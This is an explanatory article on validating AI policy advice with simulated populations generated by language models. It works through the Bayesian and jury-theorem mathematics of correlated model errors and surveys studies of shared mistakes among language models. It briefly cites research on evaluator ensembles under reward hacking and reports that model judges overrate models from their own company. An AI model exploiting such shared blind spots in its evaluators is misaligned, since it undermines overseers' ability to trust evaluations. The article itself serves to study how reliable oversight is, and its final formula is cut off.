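# When AI policy advice is tested on simulated people built from the same training data

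## Why would anyone test an AI's policy advice on simulated people?

A simulated population is a set of artificial respondents or agents that a computer model produces to stand for real people. For a long time, social scientists built these populations from hand-written rules, such as "walk to the nearest exit" or "buy when the price falls". Agents built with large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can also answer a survey question in full sentences, give reasons, and answer differently when somebody rewords a plan. Pollsters call the use of these agents to answer surveys "silicon sampling", and Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, describes it as already in use across consultancies, businesses and research institutions.

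Language models also write policy proposals. An official can ask one for a plan, test it on a simulated public the same afternoon, before any resident has heard of it, and ask for changes if the simulated public dislikes it. The plan and the simulated public may come from the same model or from closely related ones.

### Advice without an answer key

Suppose a city wants fewer cars in its centre and asks a language model to design a congestion charge, a fee that drivers pay to enter busy streets at busy hours. The model recommends a flat weekday fee. It could have recommended a fee that rises with distance, or more bus lanes and no fee. If the city adopts the flat fee, it will see the traffic, revenue and complaints that follow, but never those that the other plans would have brought. Statisticians call these unseen outcomes counterfactuals.

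A weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but a recommendation to prefer one plan over another can't be fully checked, because only one of the plans is carried out. This makes simulation attractive, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a simulation is any good. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that the usual check in machine learning, which compares predictions with outcomes, breaks down for simulations too when nobody can observe the outcomes.

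There are partial remedies. A city can run a pilot or look at other cities. Social media companies run A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions of a rule, but *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests reveal harm only after it has reached real users. Some fields can't run experiments like these at all. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes work with emergency planners, who can't run field experiments for practical and ethical reasons.

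Surveys are slow and expensive. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) add that officials cannot go back to the same respondents with each alternative design. That is a little too strong, since pollsters can describe several hypothetical plans and can recontact a panel, but hardly any local government could afford to do so for the fifth revision of a parking scheme. Simulated residents can be questioned repeatedly. Chen and colleagues estimate that one round of policy evaluation, with a 50-question survey, around 100 residents and several policy options, easily takes tens of thousands of answers, and they want to make many such rounds affordable.

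### The models involved

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. It writes by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it on a vast amount of writing, mostly from the web and books, called the pretraining text. Nearly everything the model can reproduce about how people live, vote and complain comes from this text. In a second stage, called instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests and good responses so that it answers questions. Without this stage, it might continue a question with more questions. Model names often indicate whether a model has gone through instruction tuning. In the name of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, "Instruct" marks the version that has, and "8B" means the model has about eight billion adjustable numbers.

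The adviser is the AI model that proposes or recommends a policy, and the simulator is the model that predicts how the affected people would answer or behave. In the congestion-charge case, the adviser proposes the fee and the simulator predicts how drivers, shopkeepers and bus passengers would respond.

A model's lineage consists of its training text, the parent model its developers started from, the human feedback they collected, and any outputs of other models they used as training material. Two models with different names and owners can share much of their lineage.

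### Making a simulated population

Researchers create most simulated people by giving a model a persona prompt, a paragraph describing someone, along with an instruction to respond as that person would. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. The prompt already states what the entrepreneur thinks of taxes, so the model only has to turn that opinion into a reaction to one particular tax.

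Other designers give the model less or more detail about each simulated person. Some provide only an age, a sex and an income, and the model fills in the rest. Huang and colleagues build each profile from a real user's posts and account data. Chen and colleagues use life stories from interviews, with about 13,000 characters for each resident.

The model then assigns probabilities to the possible answers and draws one, so the same persona may support the congestion charge in one run and oppose it in the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Karten and colleagues ran their agents at a temperature of 0.7. Chen and colleagues, who compared 18 models, set it to 0 wherever they could so that a resident would give the same answer every time. All the variety in the population then has to come from differences between the profiles.

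The last step is counting. If N simulated residents answer, and yᵢ is 1 when resident i supports the charge and 0 otherwise, estimated support is

(y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N,

perhaps with weights that bring each age or income group to its share in the census. The mix is harder to get right than it looks. Karten and colleagues sampled their personas from separate census totals and not from the joint distribution, and they acknowledge that correlations between demographic traits are only approximate as a result. A population made in this way can have the right number of pensioners and the right number of high earners, and the wrong number of high-earning pensioners. Taking more draws steadies the average, but it does nothing to bring the average closer to what the real city thinks.

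This example follows the congestion charge through one round of the loop, using invented figures. The transport office tells the adviser its aims, and the adviser drafts a flat fee for weekday entry, with the revenue going to buses. A script sends the draft to the simulator 1,000 times, each time with a different persona, and asks for a yes or no and a reason. Of the personas, 540 say yes, and many of those opposed cite the cost to low-paid night-shift workers. The script passes the count and the reasons to the adviser, which adds a discount for low earners and ends the charging hours at six in the evening. On the second run, 610 say yes. The office can now tell the council that the plan has "61 per cent support", though no resident has commented on it.

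### Three systems and who plays which part

Adviser and simulator are closest in Karten and colleagues' LLM Economist, a tax game in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plays both the planner and up to 100 workers. Each worker has a fixed skill level, drawn from a curve fitted to American census data, and chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Its income is its skill level multiplied by its hours. It pays tax on that income and receives an equal share of the revenue. The planner gets a summary of incomes and well-being, along with the best tax schedule so far, and proposes new rates. It can change each rate by at most 20 points at a time, then must wait a "tax year" of 128 steps while the workers adjust. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a rule, the followers respond, and the leader looks for the rule that produces the best response.

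The planner's score is the sum of uᵢ / zᵢ over all workers, where uᵢ is worker i's utility (a number for well-being) and zᵢ is the worker's pre-tax income. Dividing by income makes a gain to a poor worker count for more than the same gain to a rich one. In one version, utility follows a standard formula based on consumption and hours worked. In another, each worker agent also judges whether it is satisfied with its taxes and loses utility if it is not. A language model chose the size of that penalty.

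With the seven American tax brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93 per cent above the actual federal rates. Karten and colleagues also compared it with schedules in the tradition of the economist Emmanuel Saez, who derived a formula for the best marginal tax rate at a given income:

T′ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e).

G is the average weight that society places on people with incomes above that level, a describes how quickly high incomes thin out, and e is the elasticity, or how strongly taxable income shrinks when the rate rises. A Saez-style search that started from the planner's own schedule reached 114 per cent above the federal rates, and the Saez schedule won again in a simpler game with three brackets. These two comparisons do not support the abstract's claim that the planner improves on Saez.

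For real tax policy, though, the ranking matters less than where the numbers came from. G is a value judgement and a can come from income records, but e should describe how humans behave, and in this game it describes how Llama behaves. Even the existing federal code got its score from a run on the same simulated workers. The 93 per cent is good evidence that a language model can find taxes that suit a population of Llama agents. Karten and colleagues list their reliance on a single model among the limitations, warn that the framework inherits the model's priors, and ask for outside audits before any high-stakes use.

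They also ran a version with elections, which is closer to the congestion charge. Each tax year, candidates publish platforms and the worker agents elect one as planner. One candidate's generated reasoning was that lower middle rates would win founders' support and that teachers would not mind a modest rise at the very top. The same model, Llama, generated both this guess about the teachers and the teachers' votes.

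Chen and colleagues used much more data from real people in their simulator. Their fieldworkers interviewed 92 long-term residents of one urban community for about two hours each, about their lives and about local matters such as who should pay for a new lift or how to share out parking. The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by training it further on some of these residents' answers. On questions held back from training, it picked the resident's actual answer about half the time. Onelink-Community, a public web platform for testing local policies, can run on this model, among others. An official enters a research goal, a language model can draft the questionnaire, and the simulated residents answer it. The platform then writes a policy report covering acceptance, likely friction, fairness and suggested revisions, which is used to revise the policies for the next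 round.

Onelink-Community can run on any language model. An operator could therefore use one model to write the questions, answer them as the residents and draw the lessons, or split these tasks among several models. The life stories are real in either case. Chen and colleagues measured how well single answers match those of real residents, but this does not show whether a policy revised over several rounds would please the community more than the first draft.

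PolicySim, by Huang and colleagues, uses a contextual bandit as the adviser instead of a language model. The bandit sets a social media platform's rules on which posts to recommend to whom and how far a user's posts can spread. It is an algorithm that tries options, records how much reward each brings in which circumstances, and favours those that worked well while still testing others. A language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, simulates the users. After fine-tuning on real Twitter data, it matched the real users' choice of action (posting, reposting and so on) about 66 per cent of the time. In the simulation, the bandit raised the share of interactions between opposing camps from 4 to 56 per cent and cut the spread of a piece of misinformation from 40 to 24 per cent.

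The bandit was not pretrained on text about people, so it brings no pretraining biases of its own. It learns about people only from the reactions of simulated users. If the users Qwen simulates react more calmly to opposing views than real users do, the bandit's policy will depend on that calmer reaction. A separate problem arises when an adviser optimizes hard against such a simulator.

### Companies, campaigns and governments

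The best-funded company in the field is Simile, a Stanford spin-out whose founders include the researchers Joon Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein. Observer reported that it launched in February 2026 with $100 million from investors, and that it aimed to simulate the effects of major decisions, "from public policy to product launches". In *The Simulation Company*, a statement published that month, the founding team compare their product to the practice pilots and surgeons get before they fly real passengers or operate on real patients. They claim that companies already use it to "test policy changes", but don't name the policies. By 30 July, Simile had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. By then, the pharmacy chain CVS had used 400,000 of Simile's simulated people to work out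 how to get patients to take their medicine. Dina notes that the accuracy figure of 85 to 99 per cent is Simile's own.

The polling firm Gallup, which works with Simile, is more guarded. According to Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025, which Simile's method turns into agents. Gallup is checking the agents' answers against those of real panel members. Marlar and Ritter found the early results close enough to continue, but they rule out using simulated responses in Gallup's published population estimates.

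Political campaigns have fewer qualms about using simulated people. Aaru, a New York company, says its simulations help to select candidates for office. Key spoke to the co-founder of another firm, Prime Radiant, who is preparing tools for a British mayoral election that would suggest what canvassers should talk about on each street.

Governments have moved more slowly, as Luo and colleagues expected, because elected officials have to answer for their decisions and a faulty simulation would be awkward to defend. In September 2026, GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* described Echo, a tool that lets public officers test a message on AI personas before releasing it. The article's cautionary example is a British poster from January 2021 that asked people to stay at home and showed women doing the housework while a man sat on the sofa. Echo tests the wording of a message but does not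 test the policy behind it. In *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, two Singaporean policy researchers, Pereira and Xing, think such tools could also help test new policy ideas, and predict that organisations that discover them will be tempted to hold fewer interviews with real people.

Li and colleagues, who spent about 16 months with a university's emergency preparedness team, give the most detailed account of an institution acting on such a simulation. They knew of no earlier case of policymakers adopting one. Their model of a graduation ceremony grew to 13,000 agents, and it shaped volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans. The planners began to trust the model only once they could check parts of it against events they knew. They used it to think through what might go wrong, not to find out whether the agents approved of the evacuation plan.

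### The circularity worry

The city with the congestion charge is asking for exactly that kind of approval. Suppose that most of what people have written about such charges comes from planners, economists and newspaper columnists, and very little from people who deliver parcels. An adviser with that reading behind it may underrate how much a flat fee would anger van drivers. A simulator with the same reading may produce van drivers who take the fee rather well. Testing a claim with a source that has the claim's own origins, and therefore its errors, is circular validation. The worry comes to this:

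The adviser and the simulator may have learned about people from the same text. Where that text is wrong about people, both models will tend to be wrong in the same way. The simulated residents may then approve of a plan for reasons unrelated to how real residents would respond.

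## How much does agreement prove when two predictors make the same mistakes?

We can quantify this worry with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose the question is whether a majority of the city's real residents would support the flat fee. Before consulting any model, the transport office has no idea, so it sets the probability at 0.5, which is called the prior. The adviser then predicts that a majority would support the fee. The office runs its simulated population, and more than half of the personas also say yes.

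That run counts as one prediction, no matter how many personas took part, because a single model produced them all. Suppose the adviser and the simulator are each right 80 per cent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. The 80 per cent is invented, like the other figures for this city.

### One adviser, one simulator

The office should assign a probability of 0.80 to majority support based on the adviser's prediction alone. How much the simulator's prediction should change that probability depends on how its errors relate to the adviser's.

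Start with independent errors, where a mistake by the adviser makes a mistake by the simulator no more likely. If a majority does support the fee, both models say so with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If a majority opposes it, two yeses require two mistakes, and the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Bayes' rule weighs each case by its prior:

P(majority support | two yeses) = (0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94

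Agreement takes the office from 0.80 to 0.94, which is a real gain.

Now let the errors move together. The error correlation r is 0 when the two models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when both models fail on exactly the same questions. For two voters with accuracies p₁ and p₂, and chances of error q₁ and q₂, Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the probability that both are right as p₁p₂ + r√(p₁q₁p₂q₂). With both accuracies at 0.8, the square root comes to 0.16, so the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

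- both right: 0.64 + 0.16r
- both wrong: 0.04 + 0.16r
- one right and one wrong: 0.32 − 0.32r

Correlation adds the same amount to joint success and joint failure, but joint failure grows much more in proportion because it starts out much smaller. At r = 0.6, joint failure more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.136, and the office's probability that the advice is right is 0.736 / 0.872 = 0.84. At r = 1, that probability is 0.80, the adviser's own accuracy, so the simulation adds no information.

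| Error correlation r | How often the two agree | Chance that an agreed answer is right | Chance that the simulator repeats an adviser's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 89% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 81% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The more mistakes a simulator shares with the adviser, the more often the two agree and the less their agreement proves. An office that tracks how often they agree will see 68 per cent agreement with an independent simulator and 87 per cent with a closely related one, and it may well conclude that the related simulator is better. If it also assumes that the related simulator's errors are independent of the adviser's, it will estimate a 6 per cent chance that the adviser is wrong when the two agree, but the true figure is 16 per cent.

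The result also depends on the prior. If similar fees have usually been unpopular and the office starts at a probability of 0.3, two yeses with independent errors raise it to 0.87, but two yeses with errors correlated at r = 0.6 raise it only to 0.70. The adviser's yes alone would raise it to 0.63.

The result also depends on the assumption that the models are equally accurate whether a majority supports or opposes a plan. Suppose both lean towards approval, so that each is right 95 per cent of the time when a majority supports a plan and 65 per cent of the time when a majority opposes it. Their average accuracy is still 80 per cent. Even if their errors are independent given the true answer, two yeses make majority support 88 per cent likely instead of 94 per cent, while two noes make majority opposition 99 per cent likely. Agreement on yes should therefore count for less than agreement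 on no.

### Agreeing on answers and agreeing on errors

Agreement isn't suspicious in itself. Two good weather forecasters agree most days because both are usually right. But two predictors can also agree often because they make the same mistakes, and the rate of agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, agree on about 90 per cent of questions. Two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time, with errors that correlate at 0.7, agree about as often. When they agree, the first pair is right 99.7 per cent of the time and the second pair 83 per cent. The correlation between the answers is about 0.81 in both pairs, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell the pairs apart.

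The office needs the correlation between errors, which it can compute only if it knows which answers were wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how to do this for language models that judge text. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the correct answer for each item. For each model, Kohli made a list with a 1 for every item the model got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, then correlated the lists.

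The transport office has no such answer key for plans that the city never carried out. It has to take both the 80 per cent and the r from questions with known answers, such as old surveys or plans that other cities adopted, and assume that they carry over. That assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. For example, r might be 0.3 on survey questions about buses and 0.8 on how delivery drivers would react to a fee, and the office could not check this directly.

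### Adding more simulators

An obvious response is to consult more models. Suppose that the office asks n simulators for the percentage of residents who would support the fee, and averages the replies. Each forecast has an error with variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation r. The sum of the errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, and therefore its variance by n²:

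Var(average error) = σ² × [1/n + r(n − 1)/n]

As n grows, the 1/n disappears and the rest approaches r. No number of simulators brings the variance below rσ².

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies panels of models that score other models' output. It splits each scoring model's error into a component shared by the whole panel and a model-specific component. Averaging the scores of n models divides the variance of the model-specific component by n but leaves the shared component unchanged.

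The same formula gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent predictors that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

However many predictors agree, they count as at most 1/r independent predictors, where r is the correlation between their errors. This idea of an effective sample size comes from survey sampling. The statistician Leslie Kish used it because ten interviews on one street provide less information about a city than ten interviews spread across it.

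| Error correlation r | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models | 100 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When simulators' errors correlate at r = 0.6, any number of them is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. If a single forecast typically misses by 10 percentage points, the average of two independent forecasts misses by about 7.1. The average of ten forecasts with r = 0.6 misses by 8.0, and the average of a million misses by 7.7.

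The personas inside one simulator are an extreme case of predictors that make the same mistakes. With 1,000 personas, random sampling moves the result by only about 1.5 points, but if the model overrates support by 10 points, the personas all share that error, and averaging their answers doesn't reduce it.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) modelled sources whose estimation errors have a joint distribution, focusing on the multivariate normal case. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". The value of each further source to a decision-maker can also fall rapidly, and the total can level off well short of the value of perfect information. A city that pays for a fifth simulator may therefore gain almost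 nothing, even if the simulator is as accurate as the other four.

### Juries that read the same evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to yes-or-no questions. If jurors vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority verdict becomes more reliable as the jury grows, approaching certainty. With jurors who are right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 90 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 98 per cent. People who ask several models and trust the majority rely on the same reasoning, but in practice it overstates the models' reliability. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if they were independent.

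The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters can fail to be independent even if they don't talk to each other. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but shared evidence, shared concepts and even a hot courtroom can push all the votes the same way. Likewise, an adviser and a simulator can fail to be independent even if they run on separate machines and exchange no messages.

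In 1992 Krishna Ladha gave a condition under which the jury theorem still holds when votes are correlated. As Kaniovski summarises it, the theorem holds if the average correlation between jurors stays below a bound, which is lower for larger juries. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a more general version that also covers averages and votes among several options. In this version, a large crowd still finds the right answer if the average covariance between its members becomes small as the crowd grows. People in a loosely connected social network can meet this condition, since each of them influences only a few others. Models trained on the same web text probably don't, because each new model resembles all the earlier ones about as much as they resemble each other.

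For two predictors, their accuracies and r determine how often both are right, both are wrong, or only one is right. For three or more they don't, because many patterns of joint error fit the same pairwise correlations. Suppose three simulators are each right 80 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.4 between every pair. If they behave like copies of one model on 40 per cent of questions and err independently on the rest, their majority is right 86 per cent of the time. If there is no dependence beyond that between pairs, as Kaniovski's first theorem assumes, the majority is right only 78 per cent of the time, so the office would do better with one simulator than with three. In that case, two wrong simulators outvote a right one more often than two right ones outvote a wrong one. Kaniovski also found a family of distributions in which correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy,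 which stays at 90 per cent, the same as if the simulators erred independently.

These three patterns each produce unanimous answers on 71 per cent of questions. But a unanimous answer is right 88 per cent of the time in the copying pattern, 93 per cent under the assumption of Kaniovski's first theorem, and 85 per cent in the family where the majority does best. An effective number of votes is a good summary of how precise an average is, but a much less reliable guide to how far to trust a unanimous panel.

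The closest classical analogue of shared training text is the model in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002). In Condorcet's model, each juror gets a separate signal about whether the defendant is guilty, but in this one all the jurors interpret the same body of evidence, which depends on the defendant's guilt or innocence. They may interpret it differently, and each is more likely than not to reach the verdict that an ideal reader of the evidence would reach. But sometimes the evidence itself is misleading, as in the paper's example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. As jurors are added, the majority becomes more likely to match the ideal reader's verdict, and the majority's accuracy converges to the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

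Training text can take the place of the evidence in Dietrich and List's model. If the text supports the right answer on 85 per cent of policy questions, and each model reads it correctly 93 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then each model is right on about 80 per cent of questions (0.85 × 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.07). The error correlation between any two models is about 0.6. These are the same figures as in the congestion-charge calculation, but here the shared text accounts for the correlation. Adding models raises the majority's accuracy from 80 towards 85 per cent, but no higher. The true limit may be lower still, because Dietrich and List assume that jurors misread the evidence independently, whereas two models that went through similar instruction tuning could misread the same text in the same way.

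On the remaining 15 per cent of questions, each model is right only 7 per cent of the time, and a larger panel makes the wrong verdict more likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes look independent only after accounting for everything the voters have in common, but under some of those shared circumstances voters are wrong more often than right. Each model's 80 per cent accuracy is an average over easy and misleading questions. If the office has reason to think its own question is misleading, say because van drivers have written little about road charges, it shouldn't use that average.

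### Is varied evidence always stronger?

Philosophers of science call the preference for unrelated sources the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Landes (2021) lists work by Keynes, Carnap and Hempel among the classical treatments. If the thesis holds without exception, one yes from each of two unrelated simulators is always stronger evidence than two yeses from the same simulator.

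It has exceptions. In 2002, Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled an instrument that is either fully reliable, with probability s, or a randomiser that returns a yes with probability a whatever the truth. They compared two positive reports from one such instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. Two instruments give more support only if

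2(1 − a)(1 − s) < 1

Suppose an instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a yes at random 10 per cent of the time. Assume also that the reports bear directly on the hypothesis, which has a prior probability of 0.5. Two yeses from one instrument raise that probability to 0.96, while one yes from each of two such instruments raises it to 0.92. The repeated yes is stronger evidence here because an unreliable instrument would rarely give two in a row, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works.

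The counterexample is correct, but it gives an office little reason to question the same simulator twice. Doing so can work as well as questioning two independent simulators only if the simulator is more likely to be useless than reliable and, when useless, returns a yes less than half the time. If a useless simulator returns a yes for at least half the plans put to it, two independent simulators always do better.

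The randomiser is also a poor picture of a language model, because a bad simulator repeats its errors from run to run. If its training text misrepresents van drivers, it will keep misrepresenting them, and at a temperature of 0 it should give nearly the same answers word for word. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the randomising sources with systematically biased ones, and the thesis held again for the comparison between full independence and full dependence. In the example above, if the unreliable instrument repeats its first answer, a second yes from it adds nothing, so the office ends at 0.78 instead of 0.96. With two independent instruments, it still reaches 0.92.

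Claveau found exceptions when he allowed for degrees of independence, but Claveau and Grenier note that these arise in his model only if the sources are very likely to be unreliable. A later paper, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), objects to both models because their unreliable instruments give totally irrelevant information. The objection is fair for simulators, which are seldom either perfect or worthless. Still, the case for unrelated sources remains strong for errors that persist from one run to the next.

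Another result from Bovens and Hartmann fits simulated publics better. They found that when one instrument tests several different consequences of a hypothesis, a second positive report can lower confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose the office wonders whether residents broadly want less traffic. If they do, there is a 30 per cent chance that they would accept the charge and, separately, a 30 per cent chance that they would accept losing parking spaces. If they don't, each chance is 10 per cent. The simulator has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and if it isn't, it approves 90 per cent of everything. Its approval of the charge raises the office's confidence that residents want less traffic from 50 to 51.3 per cent. If it then approves the loss of parking too, that confidence should fall to 50.6 per cent, because the second approval makes it even more likely that the simulator approves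 almost everything. The shifts are tiny, but an office could apply the idea by including a plan it knows residents hate, to see whether the simulator approves that as well.

### What a disagreement is worth

In the earlier example, the adviser and simulator with r = 0.6 disagree on about 13 per cent of questions. Since both are right 80 per cent of the time, either is equally likely to be wrong when they disagree. A disagreement therefore lowers the office's confidence in the adviser's prediction from 0.80 to 0.50, and this is true at any r below 1. Agreement raises it only from 0.80 to 0.84, so with a related simulator, disagreement changes the office's confidence much more than agreement does. If one model is known to be more accurate, its answer is more likely to be right when the two disagree, but the disagreement still lowers confidence in the adviser's prediction.

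The office can therefore use a simulator that shares the adviser's lineage to look for mistakes in the advice. At r = 0.6, it catches about a third of the adviser's mistakes, compared with four-fifths for an independent simulator of the same accuracy. That is still useful when a run takes an afternoon. Approval from the simulated residents gives the office much less to check than an objection does. If they object that the fee would hit night-shift workers, the office can look up what those workers earn and when the buses run. Those facts determine whether the objection is sound, regardless of the model's lineage.

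Agreement from the simulator is harder to interpret than disagreement. Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement comes from the part of the error that the models don't share. The average of two models can therefore be accurate even if they often disagree, and wrong even if they rarely do. Agreement is still informative where there is independent reason to think that r is low for the kind of question being asked. A less accurate simulator that makes different errors from the adviser can add more information than a more accurate one that makes the same errors.

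All these figures assume that the adviser finalises its advice before the simulator answers. The transport office's 61 per cent came from a plan that the adviser had already rewritten to meet the simulator's objections. It partly measures how well the adviser responded to the simulator, so the office can't count it as a second opinion, whatever the value of r.

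## How similar are the mistakes of different language models?

The congestion-charge example used invented values of r, but researchers can measure real ones using questions with known answers. Most of these measurements come from exam questions and labelling tasks, which are very different from road pricing. They are still consistent enough for the transport office to use as a starting point.

### The same wrong answer

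Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of different models using results from two public leaderboards. One, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models had picked the same wrong answer.

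When both models in a pair got a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. All of the roughly 60,000 Hugging Face pairs agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 per cent of the HELM pairs.

Kim and colleagues measured agreement only on questions that both models got wrong, so these percentages aren't values of r. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a majority will support the flat fee, two wrong models always agree because there is only one wrong answer. Their measure is more useful for questions with many possible answers, such as which group will object most. An adviser and a simulator may both wrongly name the shopkeepers instead of the van drivers, and the office would take their agreement as confirmation.

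Kim and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic of a pair of models while holding the others fixed. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate of identical wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, the increase for models from the same company was only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The regression predicts about 74 per cent for two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average.

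An office that buys the two best models on the market, from different companies, may therefore get more shared wrong answers than if it bought two average models from one company. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a less worrying interpretation, which is that some wrong answers are nearly right and better models may be more likely to give those.

Models from different companies can also be linked. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22 per cent of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

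### When one model marks another

Developers often use one language model as a judge of another. Kim and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which the judge's own answers serve as the key. The judge then credits the other model whenever the two agree, so it accepts wrong answers that it shares and rejects right answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. The tested model's score is too high by

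P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(tested model right, judge wrong).

Suppose the judge is right on 80 per cent of questions and the tested model on 60 per cent. Suppose also that both are wrong on 15 per cent, and that only the tested model is right on another 5 per cent. The judge wrongly marks down that 5 per cent, but it also gives the tested model credit whenever both choose the same wrong answer. If they choose the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both get wrong, as chance would produce with four options, the two effects cancel and the score stays at 60 per cent. If they do so on 60 per cent of those questions, the score rises to 64 per cent. At 97 per cent, the rate Kim and colleagues found for two closely related Llama models, it rises to almost 70 per cent.

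In the real data, models acting as judges scored weaker models too high, especially those from the same company, and scored stronger models too low. A simulator that approves or rejects an adviser's plan has a similar role. If the pattern carries over, a strong simulator will overrate a weaker adviser from the same company, and a weak simulator will reject some advice because it is better than anything the simulator would have produced.

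### How many votes is a panel worth?

Kohli correlated the errors themselves, which gives r directly. The nine judges, from seven model families, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for effective votes they carried as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness barely changed that number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.9.

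Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell to 1.9 votes. Treating human annotators as interchangeable, Kohli estimates that a panel of ten would be worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of item.

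*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, found a similar count on a different task. Seven models, each given three prompts, checked whether a product's description supported a claim about it, such as the colour of a laptop stand. The resulting 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, a much wider gap than Kohli found. But each family had only one model, so the 0.53 measures how similar one model's errors were when the same question was reworded. Rewording a question for one simulator is therefore a poor substitute for asking a different simulator.

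Despite its 2.6 votes, the Amazon panel was right on 95.2 per cent of items, compared with 92.1 per cent for its best single judge, and an expert who rechecked 100 unanimous verdicts overturned none of them. Kohli's panel beat its best member by only 0.2 points on the main dataset and lost to it on the others. Scoring explains part of the difference. For 89 per cent of the Amazon items, the researchers accepted the reference label because the panel agreed with it, so the panel could not be marked wrong on those items. The Amazon task is also easier to settle because the product text usually contains the evidence. An office weighing policy advice has no such text, so Kohli's result is the safer guide.

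What a simulated public should reproduce is the division of opinion, and Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured something close to that. They gave 32 models items from the same three collections that Kohli used, each with labels from 100 people. They then compared the share of models choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. If m people are drawn at random, the expected squared error of their shares is J/m, where J is the expected error for one person. A panel with squared error E is therefore worth

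ν = J / E

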